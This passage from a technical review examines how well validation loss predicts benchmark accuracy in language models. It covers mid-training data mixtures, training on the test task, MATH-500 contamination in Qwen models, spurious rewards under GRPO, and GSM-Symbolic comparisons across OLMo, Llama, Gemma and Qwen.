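| Optimizer settings | schedule, learning rate, weight decay | negligible |

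The last row includes only models trained with AdamW, so it doesn't compare different optimizers. Adam was also tried, but the Adam models generally failed to converge, so the researchers left them out.

Four of their models, each trained on about 8 billion tokens, show how large the effect of the corpus is. The first two columns of losses are averages over five validation texts and five benchmarks:

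| Corpus and model | Validation text | Benchmark answers | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA (physical common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 3.96 |
| FineWeb-Edu, Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 3.01 | 3.94 |
| C4, Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 3.76 |
| C4, Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 2.94 | 3.73 |

The two Llama models have the same validation loss, but the one trained on C4 has a 0.74 higher loss on benchmark answers. Changing the architecture instead of the training data changes that loss by at most 0.16.

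However, MMLU accounts for 84% of the gap between the two Llama models, and the C4 model is better on HellaSwag and PIQA. The MMLU difference may be mostly due to format. In the usual version of the test, the answer is one of four letters, so a model that gave each letter a probability of 25% would have a loss of $\ln 4$, or 1.39. The C4 model's loss of 5.33 corresponds to a probability of 0.5% for the correct letter, which suggests that it gives little probability to any of the four letters. FineWeb-Edu consists of educational pages, which probably contain more exam questions. The instruction data in OLMo 2 and in Bilibili's model seems to have helped in the same way.

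None of these models changed corpus midway through training, so the consequences for mid-training are an inference. $K$ and $\kappa$ are positive, so the two losses fall together along any one curve. A model in its first stage moves down the curve for the first mixture. After the mixture changes, the constants for that curve no longer apply, and the model should drift towards the curve for the new mixture. The law doesn't specify how fast the model drifts. After a mid-training stage of 1% to 10% of all tokens, the model probably lies somewhere between the two curves, so a fit to first-stage checkpoints can't forecast its scores.

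Cosine and WSD schedules gave the same curve, so lowering the learning rate without changing the data should only move a model further along it. Annealing OLMo 2 on its first-stage mixture improved its multiple-choice scores, which fits this prediction, but its GSM8K score stayed flat.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that developers can choose an architecture for efficiency alone, because architecture barely affects the relationship between validation loss and benchmark performance. Their evidence comes from nine short-answer benchmarks, none in mathematics. The conclusion may not hold for long written solutions, because the looped model in the previous section matched a much larger one on GSM8K despite a clearly higher loss on Wikipedia text. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also cite work by Saunshi and colleagues in which accuracy changed with loss at a markedly different rate for models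 that gained layers during training.

### From loss on the answer to accuracy

A low loss on the correct answer doesn't guarantee that a model will choose it. In multiple-choice tests, the model must give the correct option a higher probability than every wrong one, but the loss on the correct option doesn't measure the probabilities of the others. If training raises the probability of the correct option from 10% to 20% and that of a wrong option from 5% to 30%, the loss falls from 2.30 to 1.61, but the model no longer chooses the correct option. The Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, although the power law described their loss on that benchmark well.

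Prediction becomes much less reliable when the target is accuracy. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used in 2024. They asked how many follow the usual law,

$$y=a\,e^{cx}+b$$

where $y$ is the score and $x$ the validation loss. Researchers call this law linear because $y$ is a linear function of $e^{cx}$. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, fitted it closely. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

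The 39% figure covers individual tasks in one collection, not benchmarks in general. Gadre and colleagues had fitted their law to the error averaged over many tasks, which smooths out irregularities in individual tasks. A developer predicting accuracy on GSM8K alone can't rely on that averaging.

Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of validation text can reverse the ranking of two training corpora. They compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, a broader corpus, at equal validation loss:

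| Benchmark | Equal loss on C4 | Equal loss on code in 100 programming languages |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | no difference | C4 looks better |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | RedPajama looks better | C4 looks better |

The models and their scores are the same in both columns. A likely explanation is that C4 contains little code, so a model trained on it needs a lot of training to reach a given loss on code, and by then it has become very good at English. At equal loss on code, it therefore beats a RedPajama model that learned code more directly.

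Mathematics in mid-training should distort comparisons in the same way. If only one of two models has trained on worked solutions, their GSM8K scores can differ greatly even when their losses on web text are equal. Their expected scores would be closer if they had equal loss on worked solutions. This is why ranking the three NCP-ArchPreview mid-training versions by training loss put them in backwards order, while ranking them by loss on a fixed text closer to the benchmarks did not.

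Even with the same validation text, a trend found in one experiment may not appear in another. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's models with 200 checkpoints from a study by Magnusson and colleagues, measuring the loss of both groups on C4. As loss fell, scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in Gadre's models but followed a clear trend in Magnusson's. One difference was that Gadre's version of the test offered fewer answer options. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend only in Gadre's models, because Magnusson's covered too narrow a range of losses. Models trained on candidate mid-training mixtures usually start from the same checkpoint and end with similar losses, so their range is likely to be too narrow as well.

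### Small differences over many steps

Long solutions make accuracy much more sensitive to small changes in the model. If a model gets each step right with probability $s$, and the steps succeed or fail independently, it completes an $n$-step solution with probability

$$A=s^n$$

| Steps | $s=0.97$ | $s=0.99$ | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 99% | 2 |
| 5 | 86% | 95% | 9 |
| 20 | 54% | 82% | 27 |
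| 50 | 22% | 61% | 39 |

A difference of two points per step becomes 27 points over 20 steps, but it barely changes the overall loss. If the loss on a step is $\ell=-\ln s$, then $A=e^{-n\ell}$, and raising $s$ from 0.97 to 0.99 lowers $\ell$ by 0.020. If a step takes 20 tokens and only one is hard, the average loss per token falls by 0.001. If worked solutions make up 5% of the validation text, the overall loss falls by 0.00005.

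Real solutions violate the independence assumption in several ways. Problems differ in difficulty, and if half of them have $s=1$ and the other half $s=0.94$, the average is still 0.97, but the model solves 65% of the 20-step problems instead of 54%. A model may also correct a mistake or make two mistakes that cancel out, which likewise raises accuracy above the formula's prediction. Errors can also lower accuracy below the prediction, since a wrong intermediate result may make every later step harder. The calculation shows why a tiny change in loss can accompany a large change in accuracy, but it can't convert one into the other for a real benchmark.

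It also suggests that the effect should be weaker on GSM8K, where most solutions take only a few steps, than on competition mathematics.

### Marin: lower validation loss, worse scores

Marin, an open project that publishes its training runs, including mistakes, found that validation loss and benchmark scores diverged when it tested data for annealing. Its 8-billion-parameter model uses the Llama architecture and trained on about 12.7 trillion tokens. Before the first long anneal, which Marin calls a cooldown, the developers ran microanneals to choose which sources to add. The candidates were texts considered high quality, such as scientific papers and Wikipedia.

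| Mixture | Loss on similar validation text | Benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|
| Usual web mixture only | baseline | baseline |
| 70% web, 30% high-quality text | lower | no gain, often worse |
| 70% web, 15% high-quality text, 15% FLAN | lower in most runs | best |
| 70% web, 30% FLAN | not reported | below baseline |

Choosing by validation loss alone would have favoured a mixture that lowered the benchmark scores. The developers believe that papers and encyclopedia articles contain fewer multiple-choice questions and similar formats than the open web, so replacing web text with them gives the model less practice with the formats used in the benchmarks. The success of FLAN supports this. But FLAN alone did worse than plain web text, so format can't be the only thing that matters.

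In these tests, loss sometimes points to the same ingredient as the benchmarks. In another Marin experiment, *Different Data Ablations on Cooldown Annealing*, a mixture with FLAN had the lowest bits per byte on three general text collections (RedPajama, WikiText and Paloma), and the benchmarks had also pointed to FLAN.

Loss and accuracy were less clearly related in the long cooldowns. During the first cooldown, over a trillion tokens, the loss on C4 rose considerably. The resulting model still scored 65.3 on MMLU, compared with 63.9 for OLMo 2 7B in Marin's own evaluation. In the second cooldown, which used a different web corpus, the loss on C4 fell, and the final model scored 67.6. The developers suspect that the first corpus was formatted differently from C4, but haven't tested this.

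They traced one such effect to its cause. Earlier in the run, they had doubled the length of the periodic learning-rate decays. Loss fell on several validation texts but rose on others, including collections of Reddit and Twitter posts. Some of those texts ended with a space, unlike the training text. The longer decay let the model learn more firmly that texts don't end with a space, so it gave the final space a lower probability. The higher loss came from preprocessing and did not show that the model had become worse at predicting posts.

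Training loss was also misleading when Marin lowered the learning rate of the model from the first cooldown by another factor of ten. The loss slowly rose, yet the model did better after supervised fine-tuning. Runaway growth of the weights in the output layer caused the rise, and a small penalty on the size of the outputs stopped it.

Marin acknowledged that its cooldown tests had not carefully controlled for changing the mixture partway through a run. It designed *#934 Phoenix Cooldown Mix Ablation* to fix this. The experiment compares four cooldowns:

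- the original pre-training mixture of web text and code
- a newer web corpus, Nemotron-CC, with code
- the same with OLMo 2's Dolmino data
- the same again with Marin's other new sources

The developers planned to measure loss on Paloma, loss on instruction data and accuracy on MMLU for each mixture. The cooldown on the original mixture shows how much of the change comes from the falling learning rate, as in OLMo 2's annealing tests. Adding sources one group at a time makes it easier to attribute the remaining differences to a particular group. Marin's retrospective lists the experiment but gives no results from it, so the microanneals remain Marin's main published evidence. Marin describes the direction of each change in the microanneals but not its size.

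### Fifteen checkpoints from one run

Loss predicts accuracy much better when the training data stay fixed, even after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 200 billion tokens. The main text describes the corpus as 70% mathematical web text and 30% Dolma 3, the data Ai2 assembled for OLMo 3, but an appendix lists only a mix of Dolma 3 and Dolmino.

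They saved checkpoints while the learning rate was constant and put every one through the same further training:

1. an anneal of 5 billion tokens, with the learning rate falling to zero
2. supervised fine-tuning on about 860,000 worked solutions
3. up to 3,000 steps of GRPO on 24,900 mathematics problems

The paper reports 14 checkpoints, but the model card for *Math-Models*, published by pre-to-post-olmo, lists 15, from 10.5 billion to 200 billion tokens. Annealing each checkpoint separately makes the comparison fairer than OctoThinker's test of token budgets.

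Checkpoints with a lower pre-training loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, and this relationship became tighter as reinforcement learning continued. Checkpoints with more pre-training also improved faster, and their rate of improvement grew almost linearly with the logarithm of the token count. Shen and colleagues publish the mathematics results as plots and call them early evidence.

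Their main experiment used chess, where they could afford 36 combinations of model size and pre-training length. The models learned from records of human games, then from reasoning traces made of moves, and finally from puzzles with a reward for correct solutions. The researchers fitted

$$R=f(L)+g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C}{C_0}$$

where $R$ is the share of puzzles solved, $L$ the pre-training loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $T$ the number of pre-training tokens, $C$ the compute spent on reinforcement learning and $C_0$ a fixed reference amount. For the largest amounts of compute, the first term was

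$$f(L)\approx 0.03+130\,e^{-12.85L}$$

Lowering the loss by 0.01 therefore multiplies the exponential part by about 1.14. A puzzle counts as solved only if every move is right, so errors compounding over several moves probably contribute to this steepness.

The rank correlation between loss and the fitted score after reinforcement learning strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 (ignoring the sign) as compute increased. Loss predicted the scores before reinforcement learning less well ($R^2$ of 0.70) than the scores afterwards (0.98). Perhaps reinforcement learning evened out differences in how well each model had learned the puzzle format. The formula was also accurate for two model sizes that the researchers had left out of the fit, with a typical error of 1.7 percentage points.

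These results extend the 2024 finding through post-training, again with fixed training data. The mathematics run also fixed the model size, so loss fell as the token count rose, and ranking the checkpoints by token count would have predicted their scores about as well as loss did. The chess experiment is stronger evidence because it also varied model size, but neither experiment tested whether loss can be used to compare models trained on different mixtures.

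Changing the pre-training mixture can considerably alter the results of reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* compares two 1-billion-parameter models, one pre-trained on 50 billion tokens and the other on the same tokens plus 10 billion rich in mathematics. After reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning, the second model scored substantially higher on MATH. The researchers attribute the gain to the composition of the data, although the second model also trained on 20% more tokens.

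### OLMo 2 before and during mid-training

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested an ability that general loss can fail to reflect at all. Each prompt defines endings for invented words, such as "or" for "big" and "nak" for "many". It shows three of the four possible combinations and asks for the missing one, in this case "wug-or-nak". A model that instead copies the ending from the most similar example gets the wrong answer.

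They continued training SmolLM2-1.7B, an open model from Hugging Face, with and without synthetic documents that define endings and then ask about them. The documents made up 3% of the training text. With them, the model went from almost never writing the missing form to writing it 56% of the time after 50 million tokens, and nearly always by the end. Its loss on held-out general text changed by less than 0.001. The documents had the same format as the test, so the model was practicing the test directly, but the result shows that a change in the data can greatly improve an ability with almost no change in general loss.

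Yang and colleagues also ran the test on checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B:

| Checkpoint | Ranks the correct form first of four | Writes it unaided |
|---|---|---|
| End of first stage, 3.9 trillion tokens | 53% | 17% |
| After 5 billion tokens of mid-training | 64% | 22% |
| Released model, average of three runs | 69% | 30% |

They state that the comparison can't separate the effect of further training from the effect of the change in data mixture. The learning rate was also falling, which is a third possible cause.

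The first gain, 11 points within five billion tokens, probably came from the new mixture or from random variation between checkpoints. A little more training seems unlikely to explain it, because five billion tokens is only 0.13% of the first stage, in which the model needed about 1.5 trillion tokens to rise above random guessing on this test. The anneal also seems an unlikely explanation, because the learning rate had completed only a tenth of its fall to zero. Random variation is plausible because the same run dropped back to 55% at 17 billion tokens, though most of its later checkpoints scored between 63% and 68%. Walsh and colleagues annealed the same model on its first-stage mixture, and running this test on several checkpoints from that anneal would show how much of the gain depends on new data.

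## How much of the gain comes from exposure to the benchmark's task

A model's GSM8K score can rise for three reasons. The training data may contain the test questions (contamination). It may contain task data, such as GSM8K's training questions or imitations of them. Or the model may have become better at mathematics in general, in which case it should also improve on tests unlike its training text.

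Training on task data, which the OLMo 2 developers did openly, doesn't invalidate a score as contamination does, but it distorts comparisons between models trained on different amounts of this data. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) estimates the size of this distortion.

### Newer and older models at equal compute

They tested 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters and split them at November 2023. Around then, developers began to describe putting instruction data into pre-training, or choosing data mixtures by their benchmark scores. The researchers estimated each model's pre-training compute $C$ as six times its parameters times its training tokens, and fitted accuracy as

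$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r$$

Here $r$ is the score from guessing, $c_e$ is the compute at which models start to beat it, and $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient $\theta$ is therefore the average advantage of newer models at equal compute, which was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then gave every model the same preparation:

1. They collected task data. For multiple choice, this was about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other benchmarks. For mathematics, it was about 600,000 worked problems (200 million tokens) from two public collections, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math.
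2. They fine-tuned each model on this data for three passes.
3. They ran the benchmarks again and refitted the equation.

The advantage of the newer models disappeared. In a related analysis, the remaining difference was −0.4 points on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8K, with standard errors of 0.9 and 3.2. The GSM8K estimate is imprecise, since its 95% interval includes an advantage of six points. Rankings also changed. On GSM8K, models moved an average of 7.7 places, and one moved 21.

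The researchers checked the method by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the task data for one pass. The copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. A further round of fine-tuning for both groups removed the difference.

Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain the gap on multiple-choice tests. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage when researchers compared the probabilities of the answer texts, but they were well ahead when researchers listed the same answers as options A to D. On MMLU, the newer models' advantage vanished when researchers compared answer texts instead of letters. A model that had memorised the questions should have done better in both formats.

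### What the adjustment cannot show

The mathematics data consists of worked solutions, so fine-tuning on it may teach mathematics as well as a format, and an older model could catch up by learning skills that the newer ones already had. The result shows that 600,000 examples are enough to close the gap, but it doesn't show that the gap was superficial. MetaMathQA also rewrites questions from the GSM8K and MATH training sets, and OLMo 2's mid-training included a filtered version of the same collection. Some of OLMo 2's lead on GSM8K therefore comes from earlier exposure to this kind of data, and other models could make up that part of the gap with fairly little fine-tuning.

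The adjustment also works only if extra task data eventually stops helping. Otherwise, a model already trained on more task data keeps an advantage after the adjustment. $\theta$ is an average over many model families, all older than OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5, so it doesn't establish how much task data any one model was trained on.

Fine-tuning was less effective on the most difficult MATH questions, where it reduced the newer models' advantage by a third but left it statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning data had too little of the mathematical notation used in MATH. The newer models may also have been better at hard mathematics.

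Some experiments on staged curricula approximate this adjustment by giving every model the same later training. In the experiment by Akter and colleagues, the models with reasoning data in pre-training stayed far ahead after that training, so familiarity with the task probably isn't the whole explanation. But doubling the fine-tuning still improved the baseline, so the original amount hadn't given it all the practice it could benefit from.

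The evidence from OctoThinker is weaker. Reinforcement learning trained each Llama model on the same MATH problems, but OpenMathInstruct-2 contains far more text derived from MATH, so some of the dataset's advantage may still come from familiarity with the benchmark.

### Truncated MATH-500 questions

Outsiders can't search Alibaba's training data for test questions, so they have to look for signs of memorisation in the models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and let them continue. They counted how often a model reproduced the rest of the question exactly, and how often its continuation contained the correct answer:

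| Model | Rest of question reproduced | Correct from 60% of question | Correct from full question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 30.8% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 32.0% | 42.6% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.6% | 49.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 5.8% | 21.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | – | 15.0% | 43.6% |

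The exact completions are strong evidence that the Qwen models had seen many of these questions. On LiveMathBench, a set of newer problems from May 2025, no model completed any question when given its first 60%. Similarly, Qwen3-14B-Base completed 10 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 and none from 2025.

The answers are harder to interpret. A model that recalls the rest of a question can then solve it normally, so Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score of 53.6% is not the share of answers it had memorised. Models can also guess, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 15.0% of the truncated questions correctly. The Llama base model is a poor comparison because it solved only 1.6% of the complete questions under these conditions.

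Post-training appears to hide much of the recall. The post-trained Qwen3-8B completed 5.8% of the questions, compared with 32.0% for its base model. A low completion rate in a chat model therefore doesn't prove that its training data didn't include the benchmark's questions.

Scores on other tests fit the idea that exposure to MATH raised Qwen's results. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) evaluated many base models with the same procedure. Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B scored within half a point of each other on both GSM8K and DeepMind Math, a set of computer-generated school problems, but Qwen led by 16.5 points on MATH. Legitimate training on competition mathematics could also produce this pattern.

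### Why random rewards can raise a score

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained models with GRPO but replaced the usual reward for correct answers. In one version, every answer had a 50% chance of a reward, whatever it contained. In another, only answers that matched a chosen wrong result earned one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4 on MATH-500, improved a great deal under both. But it also improved a great deal when researchers changed only the prompt or the opening words of its answer:

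| Change to Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Trained with correct rewards | 29.1 |
| Trained with rewards for wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Trained with random rewards | 21.4 |
| Trained with rewards for any boxed answer | 13.8 |
| No training, official chat template removed | 21.6 |
| No training, irrelevant text as the prompt | 19.4 |
| No training, answer made to begin by announcing Python | 15.0 |

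The template figure is from Wu and colleagues, and the irrelevant prompt is from a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*. Removing the template helped as much as training on random rewards did. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore make up for a prompt that suited the base model badly.

Other model families responded differently. Random and wrong-answer rewards barely changed OLMo 2 7B's performance, and they generally either did not help Llama models or made them worse. Rewarding correct answers did improve OLMo 2.

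#### How noise becomes a training signal

A model should learn nothing from random rewards, because the updates they cause under GRPO should cancel out. Shao and colleagues attribute the remaining signal to clipping, which stops updates from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved too far from its earlier value, typically by 20%, but still allows updates that push it back.

In a numerical example from Wu and colleagues, a token with a probability of 0.50 is clipped at 0.40 and 0.60, so the rule limits movement equally in both directions. For a token at 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. A probability can't reach 1.02, so only the lower limit applies, which produces a net upward push. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write.

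One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing Python code in its solutions, even though it cannot run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code. It got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. With random rewards, the share containing code eventually rose above 95%. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, although individual runs sometimes improved by chance.

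Writing code can't be the only habit involved. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B did worse when it used code, and it improved under several rewards by using code less. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved on MATH-500 when researchers rewarded only wrong answers that contained no Python.

#### Memorised answers or existing habits

Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards mainly help Qwen retrieve memorised answers. They repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic expressions that needed five or ten steps, which no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B beyond the original model's best of 16 attempts, but random rewards gave no reliable gain.

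They conclude that this rules out Qwen's mathematical strength as the explanation. This conclusion is too strong, because the arithmetic test differs from MATH-500 in more than its novelty. It requires only long calculations with awkward decimals, and the correct reward gave partial credit for near misses. A habit that helps with competition problems might not help with these calculations. A stronger test would use new problems of the same kind and difficulty as MATH-500.

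AIME comes closer to such a test. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 problems by 10.2 points. On the 2025 problems, written after the model's training data cutoff, the various substitute rewards changed its score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. This difference is consistent with memorisation, but each year has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. But Shao and colleagues also found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar benchmark questions, which recalled answers can't explain.

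Later papers disagree about the cause. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the effect to memorisation shortcuts inside the model. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that random rewards can help even without contamination. They also note that none of their training datasets is on the published list of sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This is weak evidence, because the list may be incomplete and the main concern is whether pre-training included test questions, not whether it overlapped with the reinforcement-learning data. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping and warn that such gains need not reflect real ability.

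The two explanations are compatible. Clipping makes already likely text more likely, and for a model that has seen MATH-500, that text can include both useful habits and remembered solutions. The existing experiments don't show how much each contributes.

The evidence for Qwen3 covers only recall. Wu and colleagues ran the truncation test on Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, but their random-reward runs used Qwen2.5-Math and Llama. Shao and colleagues used Qwen2.5, Llama and OLMo 2 in their main experiments. Neither set of experiments establishes whether random rewards would raise Qwen3's scores.

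#### Testing with known training data

Open training data allows a cleaner experiment. Ettinger and colleagues cite the random-reward results as a reason for creating OLMo 3 RL-Zero, which starts reinforcement learning directly from the base model. They removed reinforcement-learning problems that overlapped with OLMo 3's pre-training or mid-training data. If random rewards raised scores in this set-up, the model could not simply be recalling the problems it practised on. If the test questions were also absent from the training data, the model's existing habits or the prompt format would be more likely causes.

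Such checks are rarely possible because most developers publish no figures on the overlap between training and test data (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *Position*). Statistical methods for detecting training text are a poor substitute. When Shi and colleagues tested 18 of them on OLMo 2, the best scored a training text above a comparable unseen text only 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

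### GSM8K, its variants and a held-out test

The truncation test did not include GSM8K, so there is no comparable evidence that Qwen memorised its questions. Variants of the benchmark provide a different check. GSM-Symbolic, which researchers at Apple introduced in 2024, turns GSM8K test questions into templates with new names and numbers. Its harder versions also add conditions. Ettinger and colleagues report these scores for base models:

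| Model | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | MATH | DeepMind Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.4 | 35.1 | 19.2 | 24.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.1 | 38.8 | 19.1 | 16.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68.5 | 45.1 | 32.9 | 23.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 75.5 | 48.6 | 40.0 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.5 | 65.4 | 51.6 | 47.7 |

OLMo 2 scores 28 points lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, OLMo 3 scores 27 points lower and Qwen3 scores 19 points lower. All 12 models of about this size in the comparison drop by at least 17 points, which suggests that GSM-Symbolic is harder, so the drops probably don't measure how much of each score comes from memorisation.

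A harder test can also lower weaker models' scores more than stronger models' without any memorisation, because errors compound over the steps of a solution. If steps were independent, a model that gets 90% of them right would score 66% on four-step problems and 43% on eight-step ones, a drop of 23 points. A model that gets 96% right would drop only 13 points, from 85% to 72%.

Comparing models with similar scores on one test is more informative. OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 9B are 1.4 points apart on GSM8K, but OLMo 2 is 6 points behind on GSM-Symbolic and 14 points behind on MATH. OLMo 2 leads Llama 3.1 8B by 10.7 points on GSM8K and by 3.7 on GSM-Symbolic, but the two are level on MATH and OLMo 2 is 8 points behind on DeepMind Math.

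These comparisons give a rough estimate of how much OLMo 2's GSM8K score overstates its math ability. Interpolating between Llama and Gemma gives an expected GSM8K score of about 61 for a model with OLMo 2's GSM-Symbolic score, and about 56 for a model with its MATH score. OLMo 2's actual score of 67.1 is 6 to 11 points higher. That excess is small compared with the 43 points the model gained in mid-training, but it's about as large as many of the gaps between competing models.

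The estimate has two weaknesses. First, Llama and Gemma may have trained on similar tasks, which would make the excess look smaller. Second, OLMo 2 trained on Dolmino, which includes GSM8K training questions with new numbers, and this should also help it on GSM-Symbolic.

OLMo 3 improved on OLMo 2 more broadly, gaining 8.4 points on GSM8K, 9.8 on GSM-Symbolic, 20.9 on MATH and 7.5 on DeepMind Math. The DeepMind Math gain is the most persuasive evidence of general skill, because Ettinger and colleagues did not test OLMo 3 on that benchmark until after release and so couldn't tune the data mixture to it.

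Qwen3 leads OLMo 3 by 9.0 points on GSM8K, 16.8 on GSM-Symbolic and 24.0 on DeepMind Math. If Qwen3 led mainly because it had memorised GSM8K questions, its lead should shrink on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in those questions. The lead grows in points, partly because GSM8K leaves less room for improvement. Qwen3 makes 37% fewer errors than OLMo 3 on GSM8K and 33% fewer on GSM-Symbolic, so its advantage carries over almost fully. On MATH, where there is direct evidence of recall, it makes only 19% fewer errors.

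The DeepMind Math result is weaker evidence about Qwen3, because holding a test out of OLMo 3's development doesn't keep it out of other models' training data. Gaperon 8B, another open model, scores only 30.0 on GSM8K but 34.1 on DeepMind Math, ahead of every model in the comparison except Qwen3. Its developers may have trained it on similar problems, and Alibaba may have done the same with Qwen3.
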